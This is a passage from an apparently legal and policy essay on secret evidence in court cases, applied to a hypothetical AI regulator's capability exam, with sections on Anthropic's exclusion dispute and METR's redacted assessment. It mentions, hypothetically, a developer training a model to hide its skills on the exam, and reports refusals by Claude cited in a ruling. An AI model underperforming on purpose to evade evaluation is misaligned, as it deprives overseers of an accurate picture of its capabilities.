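In DJI's case, the Defense Department had to find that the company contributed to China's defence industry. Its report had a section on this, but the department blacked out everything except the heading. The trial judge upheld the finding without reading the secret text, relying on arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from other parts of the report. The D.C. Circuit reversed this part of his decision in August 2026, because judges must assess the reasons an agency actually gave. The hidden text might have given a different reason from the one the lawyers offered.

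The D.C. Circuit sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified record and decide whether DJI or its lawyers should have some access to it. In the exam example, a regulator could not defend a completely blacked-out finding by pointing to some other published reason for thinking the model dangerous, but it could try to persuade the judge in private.

A judge who reads the classified evidence without hearing from the party can notice that a report contradicts itself, or that an official's conclusion goes beyond the evidence, but he can rarely discover that the underlying facts are wrong. For example, he can check that a model's marks on a test add up to 74, but he probably won't know that the "attack" in question 31 is an ordinary command for backing up a server. The developer's engineers would recognise it at once.

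In 2004 an FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No-Fly List by ticking the wrong boxes on a form. A judge who read only the form would have seen nothing wrong with it. The agent himself learned of his mistake more than eight years later, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him under oath.

Private review can also leave a party unable to understand why it lost. In *Kashem*, the man who had travelled to Yemen argued that the criteria had not warned him that his conduct might put him on the list. The judges concluded from the classified filings that he had fair notice. He could not check this, even though the question was what someone in his position could have known.

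### TikTok and the public record

A court can avoid these problems by deciding the case without the secret evidence. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. When TikTok sued, the government filed classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 on the public record alone. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025 and said that its analysis did not refer to the classified evidence.

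Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that he was pleased the Court had declined to consider evidence the government had hidden from TikTok and its lawyers. He thought attempts to bring secret evidence into court raised "obvious constitutional concerns", and he quoted the rule from Greene's case. He left open whether national security might sometimes require a different course.

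Deciding a case without looking at the classified evidence lets the losing side read all the reasons it lost, and it tests whether the government needed that evidence. But this was easier in TikTok's case than it would be in many others. The judges were reviewing an Act of Congress, and they accepted the government's prediction that China might use the app to collect Americans' data. They didn't require proof that it had already done so. If a regulator says that a particular model scored 74 and the only evidence is classified, a judge who refuses to look at it will have to reject the finding or take the regulator's word for it.

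### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic mainly complained about when it could answer the government's case. It had let the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they were cutting the company off. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", which allowed the department to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department.

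Hegseth used two statutes. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, normally requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The agency can delay this step if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and Hegseth relied on that exception. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company received a notice on 4 March but did not receive the determination until 19 March. Anthropic then asked the department to reconsider, and the department reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

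On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had satisfied due process because it promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then gave the company a fair opportunity to contest it. The majority thought the department had needed to act quickly. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges pointed to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The majority also thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference, since Anthropic's later response had not changed Hegseth's mind.

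Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached the opposite conclusion about due process on 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a case about the other statute. She held that the government should have heard Anthropic first and had shown no urgency that would excuse not doing so. Immediately after the announcements, the department had continued to negotiate with the company, telling it "we are very close here". Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, whereas the D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute.

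Neither case seems to have depended on classified evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no filing marked sealed or classified up to late August, and Anthropic filed a public appendix of 422 pages. In the California case, the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

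That memorandum relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivering them to national security systems. Anthropic had no such access, and the government later abandoned the point. The company could probably have corrected this mistake in a single meeting if it had been heard earlier. By the time it could reply formally, Hegseth had already announced his decision and would have had to reverse it publicly. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former security officials called this "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

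The D.C. Circuit had other grounds for upholding the exclusion, including occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. An earlier hearing might therefore have corrected the memorandum without changing the decision. But the department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it could probably have waited a week for Anthropic's answer.

Judge Karen Henderson's dissent from the D.C. Circuit's ruling concerned the meaning of the statute. The Act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to include restrictions that a supplier openly builds into its product, whatever its motive. Henderson thought the surrounding words limited the term to hostile and deceptive acts. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026),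 by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her warning that the majority's reading covers any contractor able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. If she is right, suppliers might not be able to tell from the Act's text that it applies to them.

The two courts' interpretations do not directly conflict, because the statute in the California case is worded more narrowly. It requires an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

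### Can a summary expose a source?

When the reasons are classified, the government often argues that even a summary would be dangerous. The Ninth Circuit has accepted that this is sometimes true, because the subject itself may be secret, and that officials may sometimes have good reason to withhold material even from a lawyer with a clearance. The Supreme Court has described a case in which disclosure to a few lawyers led to leaks of military secrets.

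Suppose an employee secretly tells the regulator that her company trained a model to fail the exam. If 200 employees knew about the training, the regulator can safely write to the company, "We have information that you trained the model to hide its skills." If it adds that the company approved the plan on 3 May, it may narrow the possible sources to the 12 people at that day's meeting. If a second letter mentions a document that only 10 people received, and just one of them attended the meeting, the two letters together identify her, though neither would alone.

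Sometimes any accurate summary of the evidence would reveal how the government obtained it. If the company's director revealed the plan in only one telephone call, he will learn from even the vaguest summary that somebody was listening. The government's argument for withholding even a summary is strongest when very few people knew the fact, and gets weaker as more people know it or as officials find it in an open source.

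The letters to the men in *Kashem* fit this pattern. The three detailed summaries mostly described what the men themselves had allegedly told FBI agents, so the letters exposed no informant. The government's concerns about the trip to Yemen may have come from a different kind of source, but nobody outside the case can tell. The change in procedure also suggests that officials had overstated the danger of disclosure. Before 2015 they would not confirm that a traveller was on the list, but after losing in court they began to tell him which criterion he met.

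DJI's case is weaker evidence of the same kind. In 2024 Congress required the Defense Department to publish a justification for each company on the unclassified list. The department accordingly gave a paragraph of reasons for listing DJI in its June 2026 notice, including the company's links to Chinese ministries and the armed police. But some of these reasons were new, so the notice does not prove that the department could have summarised the text it had blacked out earlier.

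A judge can test the argument by asking officials for several draft summaries, from one sentence to a full page, and having them explain which detail would expose which source. If they object to the date of a meeting, they can leave it out and still disclose the accusation. If they object to every draft, they should have to explain why even the one-sentence version is dangerous.

In the exam example, the evidence would usually be the model's answers. A summary of them would not put an informant at risk, though it might reveal some of the questions. The regulator could tell the developer that its model had broken into a simulated company network but keep the network's details secret.

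## Closed hearings, special advocates and summaries

When an American judge reads classified evidence in private, usually nobody is there to argue against it. British courts try to address this with a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for the party that can't. Special advocates act in closed material procedures, which let a judge decide a case on evidence withheld from one side. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security. In *Al Rawi* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not extend the procedure to ordinary damages claims on their own authority. Parliament responded with the Justice and Security Act 2013, which allows it in civil cases in the higher courts.

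### A chip company's challenge, step by step

The course of *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, as set out by Mr Justice Butcher (2025), shows how the procedure works. FTDI, a company registered in Glasgow, designs chips for USB connections. In December 2021 a holding company owned by Chinese investment funds bought 80.2 per cent of it. In November 2024 a British minister, citing national security, ordered the holding company to sell its shares, and the holding company went to court.

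1. The government asks to close part of the case. The holding company sued on 3 December, and the minister applied nine days later. A judge can agree only if someone would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and if a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The judge agreed on 16 December.

2. The Attorney General appoints special advocates. In practice the excluded party chooses them from a list of cleared lawyers. They represent its interests, but it is not their client and cannot give them orders. They can talk to it freely until they read the secret papers.

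3. The special advocates read the closed material and argue for opening more of it. The judge must let the government withhold anything that would damage national security, however useful it would be to the other side, but must consider requiring a summary. If the government refuses to provide a required summary, the judge can stop it from relying on the point. In the FTDI case, the government agreed to disclose more before the judge let it withhold the rest on 15 January 2025.

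4. Once they have read the papers, the special advocates need permission to discuss the case with the company or its lawyers. They can ask the court or, under an informal arrangement dating from 2016, get the government's agreement directly. Officials check the messages for secrets. The company's lawyers can still write to the special advocates, but may get no reply.

5. The court holds open and closed hearings. The FTDI hearing lasted four days in May 2025 and was mostly open. The company and its lawyers had to leave for the closed parts, when the special advocates addressed the judges.

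6. The judges write two judgments. In July 2025 the company received the open one. The closed one contained further reasons that it could not read.

The judges still let the company's lawyers question two officials in open court about when the government had learned of the takeover. The date mattered because the law set a six-month deadline for acting on it. The company lost, although Butcher found that the minister had not properly stated the reasons in the order, and called the relevant paragraphs "largely formulaic, uninformative". He left the order in force because the officials' advice to the minister contained fuller reasons.

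The 2013 Act protects only material that would damage national security if disclosed, so a regulator that withheld the threshold T from AI developers only to stop them from gaming it could not rely on the Act. Judges have a separate power to hold closed hearings about other sensitive material in some judicial reviews. The High Court combined the two procedures in a case about an inquiry into British forces in Afghanistan, according to Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan*.

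### Enough to give effective instructions

A special advocate can do little for someone who does not know what the government accuses him of. The European Court of Human Rights addressed this problem in *A v. United Kingdom* (2009), a case about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained without trial after the September 2001 attacks. It held that each detainee had to know enough about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions. If officials accused a man of attending a training camp at a certain place between certain dates, he could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him.

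The government had met this standard for five of the detainees by giving details such as dates, places and the names of alleged contacts. It had not met the standard for four others. Two of these four had seen evidence about the money they were said to have raised, but not the evidence linking it to terrorism. The other two faced little more than a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups.

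The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule a few months later in *AF (No 3)*, a case about control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. The government argued that telling a suspect more was pointless if the secret evidence against him was overwhelming. Lord Phillips replied that evidence can look suspicious because officials have misunderstood it, and that the suspect may be the only person who can explain it. A hearing is therefore unfair if the suspect hears only general assertions and the decision depends on the secret evidence, however strong that evidence seems. The government later revoked AF's control order rather than disclose more.

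Two years later, in *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court limited the rule. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, lost his security clearance after police arrested his brother and cousin over a suspected plot to bomb aircraft. He sued for race and religious discrimination. The majority held that he had no absolute right to a summary of the Home Office's secret case, because he was claiming compensation and his liberty was not at stake. Lord Kerr, the only dissenter, thought Tariq was entitled to know the substance of that case.

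A company's challenge to a threshold falls somewhere between the situations in *AF (No 3)* and *Tariq*. In 2015 the Court of Appeal applied the rule from *AF (No 3)* to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had shut out of Britain's financial markets. In the FTDI case, the minister argued that the rule did not apply to a forced sale or to the period before his decision. Butcher decided neither point because he thought the company had learned enough anyway.

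Officials had told the company that its Chinese owners could use their control of FTDI "to disrupt" critical national infrastructure. When the company asked what infrastructure they meant, it received only a link to a government website listing 13 sectors. It replied that it had very few British customers, did not control where its chips ended up, could not manipulate them after sale, and competed with several suppliers of similar products. Butcher thought these replies showed that the company knew enough to give effective instructions.

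That inference is weak because anyone can answer a general accusation with a general denial. If officials were worried about one chip in one kind of water pump, for example, the company's engineers might have shown, had they known, that the pump would keep working if the chip failed. A judge could better test a summary by asking whether it lets the company produce evidence against the government's actual concern.

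### Canada's minimum

Canada reached a similar rule after using a system in which judges reviewed secret evidence without a special advocate. The government could certify that a foreign national or permanent resident was a security threat, then detain and deport him. In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that this procedure violated the right to a fair hearing. The Court reasoned that a judge could not make up for the absence of an opponent who knew the evidence and could challenge it, and that Parliament had less harmful ways to protect secrets. It gave Parliament a year to change the law, and Parliament created special advocates in 2008.

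Canada had already used one of the alternatives. A committee that reviewed security cases had used security-cleared lawyers, who could keep questioning the affected person after reading the secret file as long as they did not reveal its contents. The new special advocates, however, need a judge's permission to communicate about the case once they have seen the evidence.

Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian whom the government accused of links to terrorism, challenged Canada's special advocate system. In *Canada v. Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the system but said that judges should be generous in allowing special advocates to communicate with the person after seeing the secret evidence. It also held that the person must receive an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure, enough to give meaningful instructions to his own lawyers and meaningful guidance to the special advocates. If the government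 cannot disclose that minimum safely, it must withdraw the evidence or drop the case, however strong its security claim. The British rule in *AF (No 3)* also sets a minimum that security claims cannot override, but British judges first have to decide whether the party's interests are serious enough for the rule to apply.

### Evidence that counts for less

The EU's judges had refused to enforce a secret annex against Gottfried Heinrich over his tennis racquets. In 2013 they took a different approach to secret evidence, which was to consider how much weight it should carry once officials have withheld it.

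ZZ, a French and Algerian national with a British wife, had lived in Britain for years before officials refused, on security grounds, to let him back into the country. The European Court of Justice held in *ZZ* that the state must prove that disclosure would actually harm its security, and that judges may not presume that harm. Even if the state proves it, the state must tell the person the essence of the grounds against him. It can withhold the evidence for those grounds, but the national court must then take into account that he could not answer that evidence.

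The judgment in *Kadi II* the following month explained how a court should do this. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, after the United Nations listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. If an authority has no good reason to withhold its evidence, the court must decide the case without that evidence. If the authority has a good reason, the court may use the evidence but must consider whether a summary would help, and whether the evidence is less convincing because the person could not challenge it.

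Kadi won. The Court found most of the reasons for listing him detailed enough to answer, but he had answered them and the authorities had produced no evidence to support them. One reason, an allegation that he owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists, was too vague because it did not identify the firms.

Companies can use the same rule. In November 2013 the Court ruled for Fulmen, an Iranian firm that the EU had accused of installing electrical equipment at a nuclear site. EU governments said the evidence was too sensitive to disclose, but they gave the judges neither the evidence nor a summary of it, so the accusation remained unproved.

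### Who uses the British procedure

The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts 13 new applications for the procedure in the year to 24 June 2025. Eleven came from cases about Afghans seeking to move to Britain or bring relatives there. Judges allowed a closed procedure 16 times, in some cases in response to earlier applications, and revoked no previous permissions. They gave five closed judgments and six open ones on the substance of cases.

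The report lists every case still open that year, but only one entry records who won. Most of the others are marked "Ongoing" or "Concluded", so readers can't tell from the report how often the excluded side succeeds. It does show that the procedure can be slow. In a case brought by the chip maker Nexperia, the government applied for a closed procedure in February 2023, and the case was still open more than two years later.

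The 2013 Act required a review after five years, but the government did not appoint a reviewer until 2021. Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, reported in 2022. The UK government's *Closed material procedure* (2024) says he found that the Act was meeting its aims and that fears about how it would work had generally not come true. He also made 20 recommendations, which the government took 18 months to answer.

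Most practising special advocates in England, Wales and Northern Ireland stopped taking new cases. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024) reports that 25 of them told the Attorney General in April 2024 that they could not accept new work "in good professional conscience" until the government dealt with the system's defects. They complained mainly about poor support. According to a publication by the Society of Conservative Lawyers, one of them, Angus McCullough, distinguishes poor support from the unfairness built into any closed procedure. A government can give special advocates enough staff and training even when the person whose interests they represent cannot answer the hidden evidence.

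In its reply the following month, the government promised more training, a support office in Belfast and a confidential channel between special advocates and the people they represent. It refused to let special advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that these talks rarely deal with secret evidence and are not held in secure rooms. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) wrote that he would return only when the government had carried out Ouseley's recommendations. Some changes to the court rules took effect in September 2025. The next month, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee (2025) approved another rule, to take effect in April 2026, confirming that special advocates can file their own closed arguments.

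The government also promised a searchable database of closed judgments. Until then, lawyers with clearance relied partly on a library of paper copies in London, which the government admitted was not working as intended, and partly on colleagues' memories. Some closed judgments set out legal principles that matter in later cases. A principle that judges follow but the public cannot read is secret law by Manes's definition. The Bingham Centre, a research institute on the rule of law, has recommended a ban on destroying closed judgments.

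### The special advocate's safe

Special advocates can do their job only if the government cannot interfere with it. Some of the first people they represented refused to deal with them, because the Attorney General both appointed them and advised the ministers on the other side. The government later let excluded parties choose their special advocates. It also set up an office to support the advocates, which is inside the government's legal department but is supposed to work separately from the lawyers defending ministers. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court saw no reason to doubt that separation.

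Rachel Toney was a special advocate for Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay who is suing the British government for alleged complicity in his torture. She successfully argued for wider searches for evidence, using her papers from a similar case. The intelligence services wanted those papers back, and their lawyers discussed reporting her to her professional regulator. In January 2026, government staff went to her office while she was out, opened her safe, took files and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. They included a member of the team defending the government against al-Libi's claim.

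In *Al-Libi v Home Office* (2026), Mr Justice Chamberlain found that there had never been any basis for suggesting Toney had acted improperly. He did not find the collection of her papers unlawful, and accepted that the intelligence officers had genuine security reasons for wanting them. But he called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". The head of the government's legal service apologised for "a collective failure", and Toney got her papers back in time for the next hearing.

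Toney knew what to ask for because she had seen what the government disclosed in the earlier case. Similarly, a special advocate who had read the marked exams of ten AI models might notice that the regulator had marked the eleventh more harshly. However, Chamberlain held that special advocates need permission from the court or the government to use closed documents from one case in another. Officials also check before every appointment whether a special advocate knows secrets from earlier work that she might accidentally reveal. This could rule out the few special advocates who understand AI testing.

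### When the missing party is an engineer

In the leading cases on closed evidence, the excluded person usually knew the legal standard and wanted to see the evidence. If an AI regulator also withholds the threshold T, a special advocate can help with the threshold quite easily. Suppose T is 72, a model scored 74, and the developer has sent the advocate a list of objections to the marking, some worth one mark and others worth five. She can see that removing three marks would bring the score below T, and concentrate on the objections most likely to do so. She does not need to be an engineer to compare the two numbers or to notice that officials changed T after seeing the score.

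The special advocate is much less useful for checking whether the exam was marked correctly. Like a judge reading alone, she probably would not notice that the examiners had mistaken a backup command for an attack, and she cannot ask the developer's engineers about it without revealing part of the exam.

The engineers can brief the special advocate before she reads the closed material, for example by listing common mistakes in security tests, but they cannot foresee every error. Afterwards, she could ask permission to send them 50 commands, only one of them from the exam, and ask which are harmless. She would learn whether the exam command is harmless, and the other 49 would make it harder to identify.

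A special advocate could also call her own expert, since the government assumed in its reply to Ouseley that special advocates can call witnesses in closed hearings. It would be hard to find a suitable engineer who has a clearance but doesn't work for the regulator or one of the developer's competitors. A regulator could set up a panel of cleared engineers and let developers choose from it, as excluded parties already choose their special advocates.

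A good summary may be worth more to a developer than either of these, because its engineers can often answer an allegation by repeating the test. They would learn almost nothing from "Your model can attack networks". They need to know what kind of task the model completed, which version the examiners used, what tools it had and how many attempts it was allowed. The number of attempts can decide the result. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will usually fail if it gets one try, but it has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A regulator could disclose these conditions without disclosing the questions.

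The approach in *Kadi II* also suits a numerical score, because a judge can give particular marks less weight. Suppose T is 70 and the model scored 74, but 10 of those marks come from questions the regulator will not show the developer. The developer can challenge the other 64. Even if all 64 are upheld, the regulator needs at least six of the hidden marks, and the judge can decide whether those are reliable enough to count when the developer has had no chance to answer them. This gives the regulator a reason to show as many questions as it safely can. However, a judge might discount marks that were correct and so allow a dangerous model to go on sale.

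None of these devices makes judges willing to choose a different threshold. In the FTDI case, Butcher said that courts lack the expertise to assess security risks and must give great weight to the minister's view. He agreed with Mrs Justice Farbey (2024) that Parliament had entrusted that assessment to ministers. She was ruling in *LetterOne v SSBEIS*, an investment company's challenge to a similar order. A developer could therefore use a special advocate, an expert or a summary to show that its model really scored 64, but it would have much more trouble persuading a British court that a model scoring 74 is safe.

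## Evidence hidden by trade secrecy or inside a model

A party may be unable to inspect the evidence against it even when that evidence isn't classified. A software company may refuse to show how its program calculated a score, or the score may come from an AI system whose own makers can't explain the result. A judge can respond to a refusal by ordering the company to open its files, but a court order can't make the AI system's makers explain a result they don't understand.

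### The data behind a rule

American agencies must disclose most of the technical evidence for the general rules they make. This requirement comes from a dispute over cement plants. In December 1971 the EPA limited dust from new plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. Its evidence that plants could meet this limit included tests at a Pennsylvania plant, which had recorded 0.202 pounds. During the comment period, manufacturers saw only a summary of the results, and the EPA did not release the details until the following April. One manufacturer then gave them to an engineer, Ralph Striker, who said the sampling was inaccurate and estimated the true figure at about 0.404 pounds, which would have put the plant over the limit.

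In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal wrote for the D.C. Circuit that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, "is known only to the agency". He sent the standard back so that the EPA could answer Striker's criticisms. But he required agencies to answer only critics who show why a mistake might have changed the result, as Striker had done with his calculations.

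The same court applied the principle to redacted studies in a case about broadband. The Federal Communications Commission had allowed companies to send internet signals along power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The commission relied on five field studies by its own engineers but released them only after adopting the rule, with passages blacked out. The heading left visible on one blacked-out page referred to new information "Arguing for Caution".

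Judge Rogers (2008), in *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission*, ordered the commission to release the full studies for comment. The judges had read the withheld passages in private and found test summaries, recommendations and conclusions about the engineers' methods. An agency may decide which parts of a study persuade it, but it can't withhold the parts that cast doubt on the rest. The commission had not claimed that releasing the studies would expose trade secrets, so the ruling doesn't settle whether an agency must release data that a company owns.

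Judge David Tatel, who agreed with Rogers, noted that an agency can keep a study out of the record by not relying on it. That could tempt an agency to commission several studies and cite only the favourable ones. The court can partly guard against this. In an earlier case, it made the EPA add internal documents to the record showing what its own experts thought about a central question.

The principle may not last. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and now a Supreme Court justice, accepted the result only because precedent bound him. The Administrative Procedure Act has no provision on disclosing data, and in 1978 the Supreme Court told judges to stop adding procedures to those the Act requires. Rogers replied that she was only enforcing the right to comment, which is of little use to people who can't see the studies. Some law professors share Kavanaugh's doubts (Brooker 2016).

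The D.C. Circuit still applies it for now. In a 2023 opinion by Judge Pan, the court set aside a safety rule on window-blind cords partly because the Consumer Product Safety Commission had not properly disclosed the accident reports behind its injury figures. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the manufacturers had received about a third of the reports, and those were heavily redacted.

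In the exam for AI models, suppose the regulator sets the threshold T at 70 because its studies found that models become dangerous at that score. Unless it can use the Act's national security exception, it would have to publish the studies, and a developer's engineers could check them as Striker checked the dust measurements. But the principle covers general rules, so a developer that accepts T and disputes only its own model's score of 74 needs a different legal argument.

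### Scores that belong to a company

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved, and could dismiss those with low ratings. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its equations and source code as trade secrets. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

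In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial but did not order SAS to reveal anything. He reasoned that if a public employer bases important decisions on an algorithm too secret for a fair hearing, the remedy is to overturn the employer's policy and leave the company's secrets protected. The district settled the case, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

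The Wisconsin Supreme Court had been more tolerant a year earlier in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. At his sentencing, the judge mentioned that a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk of reoffending. The program's owner would not disclose how the program weighted its factors. The court upheld his six-year prison term, partly because Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind the score, and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

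The court ordered safeguards instead of disclosure. Judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and reports containing it must carry written warnings. One warning is that the company's secrecy prevents anyone from learning how it calculates the scores. Another is that some studies have questioned whether such programs wrongly rate minority offenders as higher risks.

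Checking the inputs catches only some errors. A defendant can confirm that the program has the right date for his first arrest, but not that it gives the date a sensible weight. A judge who reads the warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not in which direction or by how much. These gaps may be tolerable when the score is a minor part of the case, which is roughly the Wisconsin court's view. In the exam example, the score alone decides the outcome, so the developer's position is closer to that of the Houston teachers.

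The European Court of Justice took a middle course in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment suggested the customer might not pay. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, such as that a longer record of paid bills would have led to approval.

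If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not adopt a general rule exempting trade secrets from disclosure.

The ruling rests on a law about personal data, so a company whose AI model fails an exam can't invoke it. A regulator could still explain its decisions in the same way, but such an explanation can reveal a withheld threshold. If a model scores 74 and the regulator tells its developer that a score five marks lower would have been just enough to avoid needing a licence, the developer knows that T is 70. The regulator could avoid revealing T by instead saying which kinds of task contributed most to the score.

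### Systems that nobody can fully explain

Dutch officials used a system called SyRI to combine government records and flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The government withheld the risk model and the indicators it used, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. It also said that SyRI did not use self-learning methods. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that it could not check this claim, because the government had not given it verifiable information about the model.

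The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the government defended its secrecy as a way to prevent gaming. But the law that authorised SyRI did not make the system transparent enough to verify, and officials had no duty to tell people that the system had flagged them. The court therefore held that the law violated the right to private life and had no binding effect, so the government could no longer use SyRI.

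Two years later, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the European Court of Justice considered systems that might be impossible to explain even with full disclosure. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to national authorities, which compare them with criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that officials must set these criteria in advance and may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. The Court was concerned that nobody might be able to say why such a system had flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the decision effectively.

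The Court also required officials to review every match individually, without automation. In 2018 and 2019, such reviews had cleared at least five out of every six people the systems flagged. Before any lawsuit, officials can withhold the criteria from a passenger, but they must make sure he understands enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If he sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless this would threaten state security.

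The ban covers criteria that change by themselves. But a neural network, the kind of system behind most modern AI, can be just as hard to explain after its makers stop training it. It can consist of billions or trillions of numbers set by training, and even if all of them were published, a passenger still would not know why the network had picked him out.

The AI regulator would face this problem if it used one model to mark another's answers. Suppose the marking model counts 74 of 100 answers as successful attacks. The regulator may not be able to explain each mark, but it can measure how often the marker errs by giving it 200 answers that human experts agree are harmless. If the marker counts 12 of them as attacks, its error rate on harmless answers is about 6 per cent. If it never misses a real attack, the developer's true score is probably about 72. The developer would then need a licence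 if T is 70, but not if T is 73. The error rate doesn't show which marks are wrong, so the regulator should also have people re-mark any disputed answers, as the European Court required for passengers.

### What AI laws let developers black out

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the safety frameworks and reports it requires, as far as necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

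New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 let developers redact the safety plans they published, but allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security office to demand copies with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 replaced much of the Act with wording modelled on California's law, and the two laws' terms for redaction are now much the same.

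Under California's terms, readers know that something is missing, so the missing text is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense. But the developer judges what it is "necessary" to remove. SB 53 does not provide for routine outside review of the stored text, although the attorney general could presumably demand it when enforcing the Act. The five-year rule is therefore mainly useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators can compare what the company published with what it knew.

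### METR's redacted assessment

Developers also redact evidence that they share voluntarily. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw training records and test results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI.

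Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR's summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal.

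Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that it had withheld details of what was driving the acceleration because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made it harder to check METR's work.

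The second reason is stronger than an ordinary trade secrets claim, because the danger METR was studying would grow if rivals copied the methods. But secrecy also suits the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material would help a competitor. They also lose important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the plausible range for the acceleration ran from about 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, Anthropic would make what used to be a year's progress in about nine months, and at the high end in four. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether METR overlooked one.

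### Independent audit

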